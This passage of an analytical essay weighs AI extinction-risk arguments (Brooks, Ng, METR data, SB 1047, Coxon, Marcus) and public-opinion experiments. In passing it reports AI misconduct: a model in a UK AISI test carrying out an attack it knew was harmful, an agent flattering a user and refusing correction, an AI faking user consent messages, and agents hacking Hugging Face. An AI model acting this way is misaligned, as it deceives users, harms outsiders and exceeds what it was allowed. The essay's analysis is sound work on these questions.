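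Brooks would also object to extrapolating the trend, since his 2017 essay warns against "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential growth will continue. His example is the $400 iPod, whose storage doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. Growth stopped once a pocket device could hold anyone's music collection. AI horizons could level off as well, although the demand for AI that can do a month's work seems harder to satisfy than the demand for songs.

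METR's tasks may also differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Brooks's 2017 warning against assuming that a machine that performs one task well has the general competence of a person who can do it.

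However, AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes another METR study, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this well, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

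In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks kept several of his old predictions about machine minds. He expects no AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expects no robot before 2050 to understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. His record on physical machines is good. He reports that nobody has shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home, and that no robot reliably helps an elderly person in and out of bed.

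These predictions are compatible with METR's. A model can finish 27 hours' worth of programming and still fail Brooks's mouse test, because it has no continuing life from one day to the next. The disagreement is therefore about whether danger depends on competence or on having a mind like an animal's. If it requires such a mind, Brooks may still be right that the threat is remote. Russell's coffee robot has no such mind and needs only an objective and the competence to pursue it. Competence has arrived far sooner than Brooks or Ng expected, at least in software. METR's task lengths do not indicate whether capable systems will have harmful aims.

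### One in ten million

By late 2023, Ng no longer relied on the argument that the danger was far away. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* estimates the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years by breaking the scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying them. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation with less confident estimates.

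| What has to happen | Ng's estimate | Less confident estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue, with a goal that involves wiping out humanity | under 0.1% | 10% |
| Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it | under 1% | 50% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | under 1% | 10% |
| All of these | under 1 in 10 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

Ng argued that current systems already encode the fact that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. He thought companies and universities were getting better at spotting dangerous AI. Killing everyone would probably mean making the Earth uninhabitable, and governments guard the weapons that might do it. He calculated that AI would be expected to cause extinction about once in a billion years.

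Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and said he meant it to illustrate a method. He also said he believed the risk was vanishingly small regardless. The method is good because it forces people to say which step they disagree about. The less confident inputs are no better supported than Ng's, but they give a risk estimate 50,000 times higher. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 10 million amounts to 800 expected deaths over the century, and a risk of 0.5% amounts to 40 million.

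Ng's 0.1% has to cover every leading system that anyone builds in 100 years. If developers release ten a year, each can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue for his figure to hold. His reason for such confidence was that systems know what people want, but in the UK AISI tests, a model usually recognized an attack as harmful when asked and carried it out anyway. Carrying out that attack is very different from wanting to wipe out humanity, but the result weakens Ng's reason for confidence.

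Multiplying the estimates is also valid only if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all leading developers use a training method with the same hidden flaw. A leading system goes rogue 10% of the time if the flaw exists and never otherwise, which gives Ng's overall figure of 0.1%. Suppose too that the other systems would miss a rogue system 50% of the time if they share the flaw and 0.5% of the time if they don't, which averages to about 1%, again Ng's figure. But a system goes rogue only when the flaw exists, so the number to use is 50%. The chance that a system goes rogue and the others miss it is then 0.1% × 50%, or 0.05%. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.001%, which is 50 times too low.

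Ng's wording for this step does presuppose a rogue system, so he may have correctly meant his 1% to be conditional on one. But he bases it on people generally getting better at identifying AI risks, and that ability would be in doubt if a leading system had just gone rogue. Similarly, an AI that has already escaped its rivals' notice is likely to be unusually capable, which raises the chance that it could do the rest. Dependence between the steps can also lower the product of their probabilities. For example, rogue behavior might be most common in crude early systems, which would be easy to catch.

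Ng's calculation covers only one route to extinction, as he partly acknowledged when he noted that he was assuming one of the top systems would cause it. Several systems might act together, or people might survive but permanently lose control of their future, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. Ng wanted a more rigorous analysis, and he asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to list realistic scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the odds of each. In 2015 he had said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, but he was now proposing a way to start.

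## The comparison in politics, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, Ng asked Congress to fund estimates of catastrophic AI risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill meant to reduce that risk, in September 2024. Ng celebrated the veto in a letter to his readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He wrote that regulation should rest on science and accused some people of using "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence to advance their agendas". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said people were already trying to cause the harms it dealt with, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he said in KQED's *California Blinks*.

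### What SB 1047 covered

The bill applied to developers of the largest AI models, with thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in training costs. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* lists the four kinds of "critical harm" that developers would have had to guard against:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
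- casualties or damage on that scale from acts that would be crimes if humans committed them
- other comparably grave harms to public safety

Developers would have had to build in a "kill switch" before training, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours, among other duties.

Ng's label fits some of these provisions better than others. The weapons and cyberattack clauses mostly concern people who use AI as a tool, and neither depends on superintelligence. The crimes clause and the kill switch provision also cover a system that acts on its own, and opponents likened this scenario to a movie. The column in Communications of the ACM called it implausible that an AI like HAL would take over because its developers had failed to install kill switches. But an off switch is an ordinary precaution, and factories fit emergency stops to machines that have no goals of their own.

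Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, had a more practical objection to the switch. She thought it would hurt open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. She also thought the science of AI safety was too young to support detailed technical rules, and that laws should address demonstrated harms such as deepfakes and discrimination.

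Ng's best argument, which did not depend on films, was that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. The same model can help a hospital or a hacker, and its developer cannot foresee every use, so on this view the law should punish the hacker. The bill's supporters, including Bengio and Russell, replied that developers are best placed to prevent a catastrophe, and that punishing the malicious user is too little protection against such large harm. Ng's principle also works less well for AI agents, because there may be no malicious user to punish if a model attacks an outsider on its own initiative, as one did in the UK AISI test.

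Newsom's reasons were different. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger. He argued that a smaller model might do as much harm, and that a law aimed at large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, a line Ng quoted with approval. METR's later measurements are such an analysis and would have made the bill look more timely, at least on cyberattacks.

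Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that many people in Sacramento could not judge the technical claims. With so many people in the industry calling the bill dangerous, a veto may have seemed the safer choice. In that situation, a label like "science fiction" could influence people more than it should, though Newsom's stated reasons don't depend on it.

### Paris, February 2025

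The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom put her on a committee to advise him on what to do next. In February 2025 she gave the opening keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Afterwards she repeated a line from her earlier Financial Times article, "we should lead with science, not science fiction," in *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), published by Stanford HAI, the institute she co-directs.

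This time Li gave officials general advice instead of attacking a particular law. She wanted them to learn what AI is, invest in universities as well as industry, and adopt guardrails that still protect innovation. Few people would object to that advice, but her slogan was ambiguous because she didn't say which claims were fiction. A minister who thinks extinction is a fantasy could take it as support, and so could one who worries about AI-designed viruses on scientific grounds.

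Rob Reich, a senior fellow at the same institute, distinguished more clearly between science fiction and safety concerns. He called concerns about AI consciousness and free will science fiction, but he thought that dismissing safety concerns to speed up development showed "a dangerous myopia". The argument for existential risk doesn't depend on AI having consciousness or free will, so Reich's distinction doesn't rule it out.

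The summit turned away from safety. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Reich attributed the shift to French ambition, the open-source movement and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost. He also thought DeepSeek refuted the idea that safety advocacy only protects big companies from competition. DeepSeek's success shows that safety advocacy had not kept a competitor out, but a company could still have hoped that it would.

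### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

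Coxon accepted the comparison that many risk proponents avoid. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he warned that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the researcher was right and that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human goals. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe but much weaker evidence that the belief is right, because neither man's posts showed how progress from current models would lead to extinction.

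A week later, the conservative columnist Rich Lowry pressed that point in *Will AI destroy humanity?* (Lowry, 2026). He first argued that people who have seen how *The Terminator* ends are unlikely to give an AI custody of nuclear weapons. On this view, the film is a reason for confidence because it has already warned us. The warning may well have worked, but an AI that is good at hacking might not need anyone to hand over the weapons. Lowry himself writes that we will need safeguards to protect nuclear weapons and biolabs from AI-enabled cyberattacks.

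Lowry's better argument is that a hostile AI would have to do something in the real world, such as release a virus, and if it has no physical agency, people could presumably unplug it. The usual answer is that it could act through people. That September, Bengio said AI systems already have the hacking skills and powers of persuasion to do serious harm. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to act through a person and failed, which gives Lowry's argument some support.

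Lowry also thought we could not trust a deal with China to slow research, and that we might end up with Skynet "with Chinese characteristics". This is a serious objection to a pause, but it could be correct even if the risk is large, so it is not evidence that the risk is small.

*Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), a column by Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is less dismissive than its title. Greenhut described an AI agent that flattered him about a dispute, turned harsh when he asked for the truth, and refused to correct a mistake about a book even after he said he had written it. He cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that counted 1,664 real-world "loss of control" incidents in 2026, and wrote that its report reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. In one incident, an AI inserted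 fake messages from its user to simulate consent. This is far less serious than killing someone, so the total is better evidence that models misbehave than that they are about to take over.

Greenhut was more skeptical of the regulators than of the danger. He argued that legislatures struggle to modernize the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so they cannot control systems that mystify even their creators. This is persuasive against laws that dictate how a model should work, but less so against rules like SB 1047's, which would have required developers to report incidents and hire outside auditors. Officials can check whether a company filed a report without understanding neural networks.

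### Jordan and Marcus

In October, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told the French newspaper Libération that superintelligence was not an absurd idea but "a science-fiction term" (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). LeCun said much the same about an AI takeover eight days later in Seoul. Jordan didn't mind such talk as a sideline, but he thought it did great harm once it became the dominant way of discussing AI.

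According to Jordan, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, argues that we have worked out how the brain learns, that we can reproduce this in silicon, and that we can make many copies that pool what they learn, which leads to explosive growth and superintelligence. Jordan said none of these steps was credible. If he described Hinton fairly, doubting the first step is reasonable. But the risk argument depends only on building something very capable, whether or not it copies the brain.

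Jordan's strongest argument was about engineering. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and he blamed "rather stupid experiments" in which the company let agents do whatever they wanted. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. Many risk proponents would agree. But chemical plants also operate under safety laws, so the comparison is hard to reconcile with Jordan's view that the AI companies' calls for regulation are theater.

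Jordan also said that the young people who resign want attention and already have their stock options. This might explain a resignation, but not why Hubinger, who kept his job, said the same thing.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected Coxon's forecast but not his alarm. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted his account of what people at the companies think, but saw no good reason to expect extinction by 2030. He argued that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. He had never seen a risk proponent do so with any sophistication, and he found the explanation in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak and unconvincing.

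This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts extinction within four years. It is less damaging to the broader claim of existential risk, which doesn't require everyone to die. Marcus also thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, so his case against 2030 doesn't rule out later dates.

Gary Marcus thinks the Terminator scenario is fantasy, but unlike Lowry and Greenhut, he wants much stricter rules for AI. He criticized Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024, telling KQED that the veto signaled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos", although he thought amendments had already made the bill mostly symbolic. In October 2026 he warned on Fox Business that AI would cause deaths and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

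### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Marcus has a version of the distraction argument too. He believes a decade of doom talk has mainly made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all. He offers no way to separate this from the simpler explanation that investors saw the models improving.

The more common version is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines critically, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Public concern, research money and legislators' time are limited. If officials spend a hearing on extinction, they have less time for biased software or deepfakes, and the companies that sell today's products may welcome that.

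Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

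The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the P values for the number of tests. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
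| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

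If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not find this drop, although it was not an exact repeat, because June participants rated every statement and May participants rated one per category, chosen at random. June participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

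This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate themselves as very worried about everything, whereas the distraction argument is about choosing between worries.

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment that bears on whether the films themselves cause the fear. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots", and tested whether that name changed opinions. To test whether a reminder of the films mattered, they asked half the sample which science fiction films and shows they had seen, then asked about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. They explained on the politics site Good Authority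 that neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder.

Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition came from worries about the weapons themselves. Their finding about fans is less secure because people's exposure to science fiction was not randomly assigned. The survey also predates ChatGPT and was about weapons that militaries might choose to build, not AI that escapes control. Still, it counts against the assumption that mentioning the Terminator is enough to frighten the public.

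Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* argued in 2023 that people understand a new problem through examples that come easily to mind, and that history offers hardly any examples of a technology threatening to end the world. Experts and the public therefore both borrow from fiction, which may be why the films keep coming up. If so, a politician who mentions Skynet may have got only the image from the film and the worry from somewhere else.

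Neither experiment can show how legislators divide their attention, because both studied members of the public, who don't have to choose which bill gets a hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open effects on political agendas, funding and regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) did consider political leaders and judged the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and in some cases had grown. But attention to present harms could grow alongside attention to extinction and still be less than it would have been otherwise.

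The political episodes offer rough evidence on whether work on catastrophic harm displaces work on present harm. In the year of SB 1047, California's legislature passed, and Newsom signed, more than a dozen other AI bills, including laws on deepfakes and on disclosing training data. Work on catastrophic harm clearly did not stop work on present harm, though nobody knows what else legislators would have passed without the long fight over SB 1047. In Paris, governments gave safety less attention, so present harms should have received more if the two were competing. By Reich's account, most of the freed attention went to investment and national rivalry.
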